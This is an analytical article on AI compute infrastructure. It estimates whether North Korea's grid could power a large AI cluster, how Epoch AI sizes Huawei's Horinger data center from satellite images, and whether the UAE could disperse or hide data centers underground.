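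New dams take a long time to build. Kim Il Sung ordered the Orangchon hydropower project in 1981, and workers finished its five stations in August 2022. If the stations, with a combined capacity of 134 MW, run as much as the country's other dams, they average about 50 MW, slightly less than the 50 MW cluster would need. North Korea opened three more stations at Tanchon in May 2026, after years of delays.

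Provinces are also building small dams that should add tens of megawatts in total. Kim Kyung-sool, an energy researcher interviewed by VOA, thinks they will help a few villages and factories but make little difference nationally. North Korea built 6,000 to 7,000 small hydropower plants after the famine of the 1990s, and most are no longer in use.

Solar power is growing faster. A 10 MW solar farm with about 16,000 panels opened in Haeju in spring 2026 and has the highest capacity of any in the country, according to 38 North's *North Korea Sees a New Solar Power Push*. It took six months to build, and Ryanggang province in the north plans a larger one. But if a 10 MW farm produces 14% of its maximum output over a year, which is typical for the region, about 850 of them would match the reference load's annual energy use. Even the 50 MW cluster would need 43, plus batteries to run at night.

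Nuclear power could have made the cluster's share of national output smaller. Under a 1994 agreement, the United States promised North Korea two 1 GW reactors, but work stopped in 2003. A small experimental reactor at Yongbyon now appears to be starting up. Outside experts usually put its electrical capacity at 25 to 30 MW, about half of what the 50 MW cluster would draw.

### Pyongyang and the countryside at night

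Satellite measurements of North Korea's lights at night are some of the best independent evidence on its power supply. 38 North found that most of the country grew brighter between June 2023 and June 2026, with larger increases in Pyongyang and around the port of Haeju.

Recent visitors to Pyongyang have not reported blackouts, and photographs show more air conditioners on apartment buildings. Visitors see only what the government lets them see, but the satellite images also suggest that the capital's supply has improved. Some people who have left the country remember getting power in the countryside for an hour a day or less, although statues of the leaders often stay lit all night.

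38 North also compared three North Korean places with Mongolian ones of similar area. The Mongolian places were 27–35% brighter despite having far fewer people. Adjusted for area, Ulaanbaatar gives off about five times as much light per resident as Pyongyang, and Arvaikheer, a Mongolian provincial capital, more than seven times as much as Haeju. The rural comparison is less reliable because both places are so dark that small image-processing errors have a large effect.

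The brighter images and the flat estimates of electricity output can both be right, because modern lamps produce more light from the same power and many households charge a battery from their own solar panel during the day. In March 2026, Kim Jong Un told the country's parliament that electricity and coal were the two sectors struggling most to keep up with demand.

### Can the state black out everyone else?

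Most North Koreans outside Pyongyang get about four hours of electricity a day, VOA reports, and the two-tier grid supplies the military and industry first. A government that already rations power this way would hardly hesitate to favor an AI cluster, and this argument is convincing for a 50 MW cluster.

For the reference load, the argument fails because households already use so little electricity. Even if the cluster stood beside a large power plant and avoided line losses, cutting off every home would free enough electricity only if homes used 42% of the national total, which is very unlikely when most have power for a few hours a day. The government would have to take much of the shortfall from the factories and military sites it now protects.

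Tak Sung-han, a South Korean defense researcher, estimates that North Korea's arms industry had an operating rate of 29.4% in 2024, according to Segye Ilbo's *북한 군수산업 가동률 30% 수준…장기전 수행은 어려워*. He sets the rate for the industry's best year at 80%, so output in 2024 was about 37% of the record. He expects power shortages to limit output further.

Those factories now earn a large part of the country's income. Lim Soo-ho of the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank, puts the value of arms exports and troop deployments to Russia at about $11 billion by the end of 2025. At the same pace, they would bring in roughly $5 billion in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says* (2026). The Bank of Korea estimates North Korea's national income at $33.8 billion. At Epoch AI's capital costs,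 the reference load would cost $38 billion to build, and a 50 MW cluster about $1.9 billion. Shutting down arms factories to power a cluster would therefore cut off one of the few sources of income that could pay for it.

The nuclear program also needs electricity, including for uranium enrichment. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has studied a new building at Yongbyon that may be used for enrichment. Coal mines and electric railways are even harder to cut off, because the power plants supplying a cluster might then run short of coal. In 2003, North Korean state media listed late coal deliveries to power stations among the effects of the electricity shortage.

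### Why enough energy may still not be usable

Computers need electricity at a steady voltage and frequency. When consumers draw more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Voltage sags at the end of long, overloaded lines. North Korea doesn't publish voltage or frequency measurements, but a grid with this many blackouts and such high losses very probably has both problems.

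A data center on such a grid could receive enough energy over a day and still be unable to run. Low voltage can stop the motors in pumps and chillers, and a rack of modern AI chips overheats very quickly without coolant. Batteries can protect the computers from short disturbances, but using them many times a day wears them out, and they run down if the supply stays poor for hours. As in Iran, every unplanned outage would also set a training run back to its last saved copy.

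A large cluster would also make the grid less stable. If a fault disconnected the reference load, North Korea's power plants would suddenly be producing about 70% more than the remaining customers used. Safety equipment would have to shut down plants within seconds, and a mistake could black out the country. Even a 10% swing in the reference load, which could happen whenever thousands of chips pause together, would equal 4% of national output. A complete shutdown of the 50 MW cluster would equal only 2% of national output, and batteries could soften the change.

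The government could avoid some of these problems by connecting a cluster directly to its own power station. That would be feasible for a 50 MW cluster, though a hydropower station would need backup in winter. No single North Korean plant is likely to produce a steady 1.2 GW, since all the thermal plants together averaged less than that.

### What computers does North Korea have?

North Korean AI research goes back at least to Eunbyul, a 1998 program that plays the board game Go, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). Some of the research involves foreign partners, although UN Security Council Resolution 2321 has prohibited scientific and technical cooperation with the country since 2016. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) covers these partnerships.

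The best public evidence about North Korea's computing hardware comes from its scientists' papers. Kim Min-jung of INSS studied papers published between 2023 and 2026 by Kim Il Sung University and other institutions. The papers mention two Nvidia chips, the Tesla P100 and the GeForce RTX 2070, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a smartphone processor. All three went on sale between 2016 and 2018, according to 羅 (2026), *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*.

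Matching the rated speed of one H100 would take almost a hundred P100s. Kim concludes that the institutes have servers and consumer graphics cards good enough for face recognition, speech synthesis and tracking objects in video, but that the papers do not show any large AI infrastructure. She thinks the chips came second-hand or through third countries. Researchers could have better machines that they don't mention in international journals, especially for military work.

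In November 2026, the state-run Pyongyang Times listed North Korea's top ten IT businesses, according to 이 (2026), *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각*. They include a Kim Il Sung University institute that works on generative AI and another that has built its own cloud computing system. A cloud system needs some kind of data center, but a few racks would be enough. No large AI data center in North Korea is publicly known.

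Hackers need much less computing than model developers. The North Korean group Kimsuky runs existing AI models on its own servers, partly to search stolen documents, according to 24tv.ua's *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ* (2026). The software it uses, including Ollama and GPT4All, can run on a single ordinary computer. Kim Sang-bae argues in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that the country can be dangerous with such tools even though it lacks the chips, data and electricity to build cutting-edge models. In October 2026, North Korea demonstrated small AI models in drones and missiles. These uses don't require a frontier cluster, so the power shortage does little to prevent them.

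### Renting computers abroad

North Korea could avoid its electricity problem by using computers in other countries. The 2024 study of its AI research warned that shell companies could rent cloud computing for the country, but did not accuse any provider, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers*. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that North Korean IT workers had already used foreign commercial AI services to code and to disguise their identities while working for companies abroad.

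Lack of money would not necessarily prevent North Korea from running such a cluster. Actualno's *Как Северна Корея създаде най-добрата армия от хакери в света* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, North Korea stole $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October 2026, bringing its total thefts to $13 billion. North Korea denies it. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 63,000 of them, the equivalent of a 50 MW cluster, would cost $1.1 billion a year, so $6 billion could pay for about five years. At that price, the reference load's 1.27 million H100e would cost $22 billion a year.

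Spending stolen money on that scale would be much harder than stealing it. The thieves first have to convert the cryptocurrency without losing it to investigators, and the US government is already trying to seize $1.2 billion linked to the Binance theft. Few companies could rent out 63,000 advanced chips, and they would want to know who such a large customer was. If they later learned it was North Korea, they could cut off access during a training run.

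A smaller order would attract less attention. A shell company could rent a thousand H100s for three months for about $4.4 million, which would give North Korea far more computing power than its published research suggests it has at home. There is no public evidence that North Korea has done this. Russia could offer computers more openly in exchange for weapons, but the largest Russian AI machine described in detail has only about 500 H100e.

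## Huawei's Horinger data center: estimating a cluster from satellite images

Nobody has publicly identified a large AI data center in North Korea, but that is evidence against one only if outsiders would notice it. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, tests how much outsiders can learn from satellite images. Huawei has announced the site but does not publish its capacity. Epoch AI, relying mostly on satellite images, estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power, and its less efficient chips account for the rest of the gap.

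### What the images show

The campus has three zones on the sites of demolished villages. Free, frequent images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst has to buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from other big, flat-roofed buildings, such as warehouses and factories, by the equipment on and around them. Cooling units look like rectangles with fans on top and stand on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the building. There is also a substation nearby. In the United States this is normally an open yard of metal frames, but in China it is often inside a plain building that can be identified only by the cables coming out of it.

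Epoch AI also used the cooling equipment to help decide which parts of Horinger to count. The West and South zones have enough cooling for AI chips, but the North Zone does not. The table uses Epoch AI's log to track the two AI zones and gives running totals for the whole site.

| Date | Evidence | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
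| February 2025 | Building 1 is structurally complete, Building 4 still lacks some cooling towers, and shells of Buildings 2 and 5 are going up | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans are turning at Building 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapor rises above Building 1 but not Building 4, which has a crane over it | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 4, and cars are parked in front | 87 | 41,000 |
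| August 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 5, and Building 6 is under construction | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 opens, three months after a local completion filing | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 opens | 351 | 141,000 |

A single satellite image can show that a fan is moving because many satellite cameras record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. The three colors line up on stationary objects such as walls and parked trucks, but a turning blade moves between exposures and leaves colored streaks. Vapor above a cooling tower is also a good sign that a building is running, but it is easiest to see in cold weather, so its absence in July would be weak evidence that the building is idle.

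The dates in the log depend on when a satellite took a clear picture. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of the site. Building 1 could have started at any time between February 24 and June 11, 2025, and Building 4 could have reached full operation at any time between early March and mid-May 2026.

### From cooling equipment to megawatts

The amount of heat that a cooling system can remove indicates how much power the site can use. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that their capacity closely follows features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. Once analysts have a capacity for each unit, they can work out the IT power:

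- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a number somewhat above 1 that accounts for the heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts 3 gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 = 211.7 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

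Four buildings at Horinger have dense cooling, and Epoch AI estimates their combined capacity at 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Those two figures agree well with the cooling estimate if they are for IT power. If they are for the whole facility, they imply only about 250 and 190 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, and the cooling estimate looks somewhat high.

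Epoch AI's estimate assumes 76% rack occupancy, the reported average for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. Multiplying 286 MW by 0.76 gives 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects when the fourth building opens. The current 170 MW therefore seems to include the same reduction, and the three working buildings could support about 224 MW if full. This makes 2.1 kW per H100e a better estimate of the site's efficiency than 1.6 kW.

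The occupancy rate is still a weak point. The New Area has 62 data center projects at various stages, and Huawei's halls could easily be fuller or emptier than the average.

### From megawatts to H100e

Epoch AI then has to assume which chips are inside. It infers the likely ones from what the company owned at the time, allowing three months between sale and use. Xataka reports that this method gives about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B for Horinger.

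When the type of chip is known or assumed, the formula is:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 is the combined overhead for servers and networking (1.53 × 1.14). Dividing Horinger's 170 MW by 1.74 leaves 98 MW for the AI chips, or about 0.86 kW each. Epoch AI took this factor from an Nvidia system because it had no equivalent breakdown for most other servers. If Huawei's servers use more power on networking, for example, the same 170 MW would support fewer chips.

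A 910C has 76% of the performance of an H100, according to Huawei's own figures. The 105,000 newer chips therefore come to about 80,000 H100e, and the older ones bring the total to about 81,000. If the 910C had only 60% of an H100's performance in practice, the newer chips would come to 63,000 H100e.

Local officials put the AI computing capacity of the whole New Area at 146,000 petaflops, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. This figure allows a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone, which is 160,000 petaflops and at first sight exceeds the total for the area.

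The two figures probably count operations at different precisions. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, and the Ascend chips are about half as fast at 16-bit operations. If the officials count 16-bit operations, Huawei's site has about 80,000 petaflops, or 55% of the New Area's total, which is plausible for one of the largest AI data centers in China. If they also count 8-bit operations, either their figure is out of date or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

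### How wrong could the estimate be?

Epoch AI's margin of error is a factor of 1.4 for about 80% of its estimates, which gives Horinger a range of 121 to 238 MW. Assuming the same chips, the site would have 58,000 to 113,000 H100e.

The figure for Colossus 2 is also an estimate. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and about equally large, the 80% range for the ratio between the sites extends by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, so Horinger would have between 4.5% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye's conclusion still holds by a wide margin, because even the top of that range is only about an eighth of the American site's capacity.

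The error margin could be too narrow for Chinese sites. Epoch AI has checked its cooling model against a known cooling capacity only twice, and both estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data, so the error could be larger at a new site. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate.

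Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its cooling-tower model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat than towers of similar size. The model can also miss capacity, because standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside to count.

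New Chinese designs may also be hard to assess from satellite images. The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, has no central chiller plants, and its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The campus still needs some kind of outdoor equipment to release its heat, but analysts have few similar sites to compare it with.

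Al Jazeera's open-source unit used satellite images to follow Galaxy from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a working first phase, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. Lebanon24 puts the first phase at almost 200 MW, but Tom's Hardware reports that the developer, Envision, has built 120 MW. Cooling alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

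### How much of the world's computing has Epoch AI found?

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100 equivalents. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for early November was 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the exact world total, which Epoch AI infers from chip sales.

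Most of the missing computing is probably not secret. Epoch AI generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and sites that will have less than about 100 MW of IT power when finished, although it uses a lower threshold outside the United States. Smaller sites are also harder to find, and there may be many of them. Together, a hundred 50 MW sites would have as much IT power as five reference loads.

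Still, with 44% coverage, a large site could remain undiscovered. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then confirms them with satellite images. It is therefore more likely to miss sites in places where companies don't publicize them and journalists don't visit.

### What other records add

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for verifying construction and visible equipment but poor for measuring what happens inside. The study contains two useful cases, but it isn't a fully independent test of the method because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

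The first is Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the UAE. On April 21, 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows that workers had not yet finished the foundations. The metal frames were only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images would have been a better basis for forecasting the opening date than the press release.

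The second is Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW, and a later image showed another of about the same size. The study estimated that this one could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. Photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines on the site. By October 2025, a satellite image showed 12, within the permitted 15. In both comparisons, the images were useful because they could be checked against published figures.

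Applications for air permits also list the backup generators or turbines a developer intends to install and often include building plans, so they give information about future construction that images can't. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on power. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. But permits can go out of date, and the largest sites increasingly have far less backup power than they need to run at full load.

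Power records could be even better evidence, since they measure actual consumption, while fans and substations show only how much a site could use. Chinese power companies do not publish the electricity use of individual customers, so outsiders usually lack these records. If Horinger runs at the usual 60–80% of capacity, its computers draw 100 to 140 MW on average.

Thermal images can help determine whether a building is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal cameras on drones, which can also show what kind of cooling and power equipment a site has. HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to tell neighbouring buildings apart. The Federation of American Scientists study recommends testing such images on data centers but does not test them itself. Thermal images may be less informative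 at Horinger than at a dry-cooled site, because evaporation removes a lot of heat without warming the surroundings much.

Customs data can show how many chips entered a country, but not which building they went to. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, while about two million advanced chips reached China through schemes that concealed their destination. Official import records would miss many of those two million. They are also of little use for studying Horinger, because Huawei can deliver its own chips there without sending them across a border.

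### Chips, users and training runs

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them the type and number of chips or the power they consume. Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power, but they are still right about chips. The only direct hint about the chips comes from images taken before the roof goes on, which may show where the rows of racks will stand. Such images could help estimate the number of racks but wouldn't show whether they will hold Huawei or Nvidia hardware.

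Satellite images also can't show who uses a data center, so they can't confirm local officials' claim that over 80% of Horinger's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 km away. Images of China also miss the computers that Chinese customers use in other countries. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese customers have remote access in 2026 to foreign computers equivalent to about 1 million H100s. That is about 12 times Horinger's capacity.

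A turning fan shows that a building is giving off heat, but the chips inside could be training a model, answering users' questions (inference) or doing very little. The Chinese internet company Tencent estimates that AI chips in China's computing centers are in use less than 30% of the time on average, ABC Color reports. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. In satellite images, an inference cluster could look exactly like a training cluster.

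An electricity meter might reveal a training run through swings in the load, but occasional satellite photographs would miss them. The finished model sometimes provides a clue to the hardware. Fernholz reports that the researcher Will DePue analyzed openly released Chinese models and found signs in their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If his method is sound, it identifies the chips but not the data center, and it works only after a developer releases the model.

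### Without permits or a press

Horinger is a fairly easy Chinese site to assess because Epoch AI could supplement satellite images with an official groundbreaking, a reported occupancy rate and a local notice that Building 2 was complete. Huawei's documents also describe servers at the campus that the company designed mainly for training and running large models. Even the forecast for Building 6 uses a report that it can hold 100,000 chips. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite monitoring for less transparent countries, but both of its own cases had announcements or public records to compare with the images.

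Without such records, an analyst could still estimate Horinger's power from the cooling equipment, but the estimate of its computing capacity would be much less precise. It could range from 58,000 H100e, for 121 MW of Huawei chips, to about 300,000, for 238 MW of recent Nvidia chips as efficient as those planned for Stargate UAE. If the analyst also had no occupancy rate and assumed full buildings, the top of the range would rise to almost 400,000. The analyst would then have a sevenfold range, even with good pictures of every building.

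Finding the site could be harder than measuring it. The Federation of American Scientists study expresses doubt that analysts can reliably identify large data centers from images alone without already knowing where to look. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi by searching a county for newly cleared land, but only after a newspaper had named the county.

A government with a large intelligence budget could search much more widely. Commercial high-resolution images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering the whole country once would cost about $1.8 million for North Korea and $260 million for Russia, excluding analysis. Analysts can also narrow the search by following transmission lines from known power plants and substations, since a site drawing 1.2 GW needs heavy lines or its own power plant.

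In Russia and Iran, analysts would have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, which also use fans and substations. Long rows of backup generators would suggest an AI cluster, since a mine can stop when the power fails. Russia's grid operator publishes data center capacity by region, and a new 1.2 GW load in the Northwest would stand out in those figures unless officials left it out.

North Korea offers no such figures, but its power shortage would help outside analysts. Because the reference load would take so much of the country's electricity, analysts could look for new power lines to the site and for cities that had become darker at night. They could also count the cooling equipment, since the site would need up to 40 cooling towers like those in Omaha or about 600 chillers like those at Colossus 2. A 50 MW cluster would need only two of these towers or about 30 chillers, and could be mistaken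 for part of a factory.

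## The UAE's dispersal plan and North Korea's Yongbyon plant: can a large site be hidden?

The satellite images that let researchers estimate Horinger's capacity would also let an enemy pick it as a target. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and another in Bahrain, and Reuters reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. An air strike in April reportedly hit the data center at Sharif University in Tehran.

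### The map in Iran's video

Also in April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE could be next. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the location was not publicly known.

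It was not much of a secret, though, because the presidents of both countries had attended the campus's unveiling in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Epoch AI's satellite log shows workers clearing the land on June 9, 2025, and two partly built buildings on November 16, about five months before the video. The log does not show when Epoch AI first published the location, but this was probably after November 2025, when its database covered only American sites.

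Iran would not have needed the database to find the campus. The UAE covers about 84,000 square kilometres, so at $15 per square kilometre, high-resolution images of the whole country would cost roughly $1.3 million. The campus was planned to cover 26 square kilometres beside an air base that Iran was already attacking, so it would not have taken long to find.

The threat has continued since the strikes ended. Zanon reports that in October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the war resumed.

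### What the UAE may change

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Reuters' anonymous sources expect the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster to stay where it is, with added protection against drones and missiles. The other 4 GW would probably be spread across several sites around the country. Officials are considering building some of these sites underground and perhaps storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely measures include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and duplicate power and cooling systems.

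None of this is certain. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or what the changes would do to the cost and schedule. G42 says that work is progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details for security. An executive at a state AI company said in October that construction "never stopped" and that the first 200 MW was almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*

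These accounts do not conflict, because crews can finish the first buildings while planners move the later ones. Everything beyond Stargate UAE is still only planned, as Zanon notes, so a redesign would waste little finished work. Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that the UAE is also considering building parts of Dubai's new airport underground, which makes the reported policy change more believable.

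Dispersal would make the UAE's computing harder to destroy, but not much harder to find. If the 4 GW were split among 20 sites of 200 MW each, a successful attack on one would remove 5% of that capacity. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes the reasoning as avoiding a target that nobody could miss. But a 200 MW site with air-cooled equipment like that at Colossus 2 would still have about 119 large chillers outside. With its chips, it would cost about $7.6 billion, easily enough to justify using a missile on it. The government would have to defend 20 such sites, and the site that Iran has already put on a map would still be the largest.

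### Training one model at several sites

Splitting up a cluster affects how well it can train a model. In a simple form of training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. Each group calculates how to change its copy's parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, to reduce the model's errors. The groups then average these changes, apply the same update and start the next step.

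In distributed training, some of this traffic has to travel between sites. The most frequent exchanges are between chips that share one copy of the model, and engineers try to keep these inside a building. The averaged corrections need to cross the long-distance link only once per step.

For a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If each step takes 20 seconds and the network can send data for half of that time while the chips keep calculating, the link has to carry about 1.6 terabits a second. If the chips have to stop and wait, and the operator accepts a pause of only one second, the link has to carry 16 terabits a second, which a pair of modern optical fibres can do over a few hundred kilometres. A dedicated line between large sites is therefore feasible, but an ordinary business internet connection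 would be far too slow for this method.

Distance causes a smaller delay. Light travels through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip over 250 km of cable, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to the mountains of Fujairah, takes 2.5 milliseconds. Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes more than 500,000 steps, says Liu Yunjie, who directs a large Chinese research network, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. One round trip per step would add only about 21 minutes over 500,000 steps.

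But if the frequent exchanges have to cross the same cable, 3,000 of them per step would add 7.5 seconds to each step, or about six weeks over the run. This is why Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* warns that a scattered cluster may deliver less useful computing for the same money. The warning is fair, but the size of the loss depends on how well engineers divide the work.

There is little public evidence on how large the loss is in practice. Liu's network links 40 Chinese cities across 2,000 km, and Chinese media claim that it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl, a data-center services company, calls the claim remarkable if validated, but without an independent test the claim is weak evidence. Google DeepMind's decision to train across more than one campus is probably better evidence that the loss is tolerable, though it doesn't show how large the loss is.

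Scattered sites would need 1.22 GW at 98% efficiency, or 1.33 GW at 90%, to do the same work as the reference load. Even at 90%, the added demand would be less than that from raising the PUE from 1.2 to 1.4.

The loss also applies only to training runs too big for one site. If the UAE divided its computing the way Epoch AI expects the industry to, about two-thirds would go to experiments and inference. Most of that work fits easily within 200 MW.

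### Substations, spare turbines and cost

Zanon points out that each new site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling. Buildings on a single campus can share spare equipment, but separate sites can do so only to the extent that power lines connect them.

Dividing the load among separate plants requires more gas turbines. A single plant for the reference load would need 47 turbines like xAI's, including six spares. Five plants, each serving 200 MW of IT power, would need nine working turbines and three spares apiece for the same reliability, or 60 turbines in total. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the 13 additional turbines would cost about $1.1 billion.

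A grid connection would reduce the need for spares, because a site could draw on power plants elsewhere. But the UAE is considering duplicate power systems partly because an attack could cut that connection.

Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) reports that the research firm 451 Research expects data centers in the UAE to cost an average of $11 million per megawatt between 2026 and 2030. That is $11 billion for a gigawatt, presumably without the chips. If hardened buildings, extra substations and duplicate cooling raised this construction cost by a quarter, each gigawatt would cost another $2.75 billion, or about 7% of the $38 billion total including chips. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds could afford that, and probably twice as much.

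Delays may be a bigger obstacle. Twenty sites need at least 20 substations, and large transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive. But a grid with little spare capacity in any one place can connect several 240 MW loads more easily than a single 1.2 GW load. S&P expects the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi to take until about 2029, while Epoch AI estimates January 2028. If S&P is right, the government has several years to find sites for the rest.

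Dispersal could also complicate the UAE's relations with Washington. American officials have to be confident that the chips they license stay where they are supposed to be, and dispersal would give them many more buildings to check.

### Why an underground data center would still be visible

Companies in the United States, Europe and China have put data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah in the north and Fujairah in the east have mountains. Ras Al Khaimah is much closer to Iran than Al Dhafra is, so defenders there would have less warning of an attack.

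Putting computers underground does not get rid of their heat. A site with 200 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 produces 240 MW of heat, and rock conducts heat poorly. If the tunnels had 100,000 square metres of wall and the rock ten metres behind it stayed 20 degrees cooler than the wall, the rock would carry away about half a megawatt. The cooling system would have to bring almost all the rest to the surface.

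To remove the site's heat with air that warmed by 15 degrees, fans would have to move about 14,500 cubic metres a second. Evaporative cooling would instead use around 8,600 cubic metres of water a day. Either method needs a lot of outdoor equipment. Epoch AI considers cooling equipment the main feature that makes large data centers discoverable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes infrared images as a particularly promising way to find concealed sites, because computers give off so much heat.

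The power supply is just as hard to conceal. A 240 MW load needs a substation with heavy lines or cables, or a power plant with its own fuel supply and exhaust. Digging leaves traces too. Underground halls covering 30,000 square metres, about four football pitches, with 6-metre ceilings would mean removing 180,000 cubic metres of rock. Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space, so trucks carrying 20 cubic metres each would need about 13,500 trips.

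Many people would also know about the project. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene needs a few thousand construction workers, and an underground site would need tunnelling crews too.

Still, an observer who notices the digging may not know what it is for. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some ways of detecting underground construction cannot distinguish a data center from anything else. Baker and colleagues (2025) are also less confident than Wasil and colleagues. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they think inspectors would struggle to find underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites if the operators also had strong security. That is plausible for a small site but hard to believe for one that gives off 240 MW of heat.

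Protection is a better reason to build underground than concealment. Servers and networks make up about $5.2 billion of the $7.6 billion cost of a 200 MW site, and rock could shield them from most drones and missiles. The cooling equipment and substation would remain exposed, and a successful strike on either could stop the computers for months. Duplicate cooling equipment and substations would therefore be as important as the tunnels.

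### The new building at Yongbyon

North Korea's nuclear program offers a test of how quickly outsiders can recognize a secretive state's industrial building. In mid-December 2024, workers at the Yongbyon nuclear complex began digging foundations for what is probably a uranium enrichment plant. By April 2025, they had put up a steel frame, a roof and a security wall about 600 metres long. By June 6, the outside was finished, according to CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* (2025).

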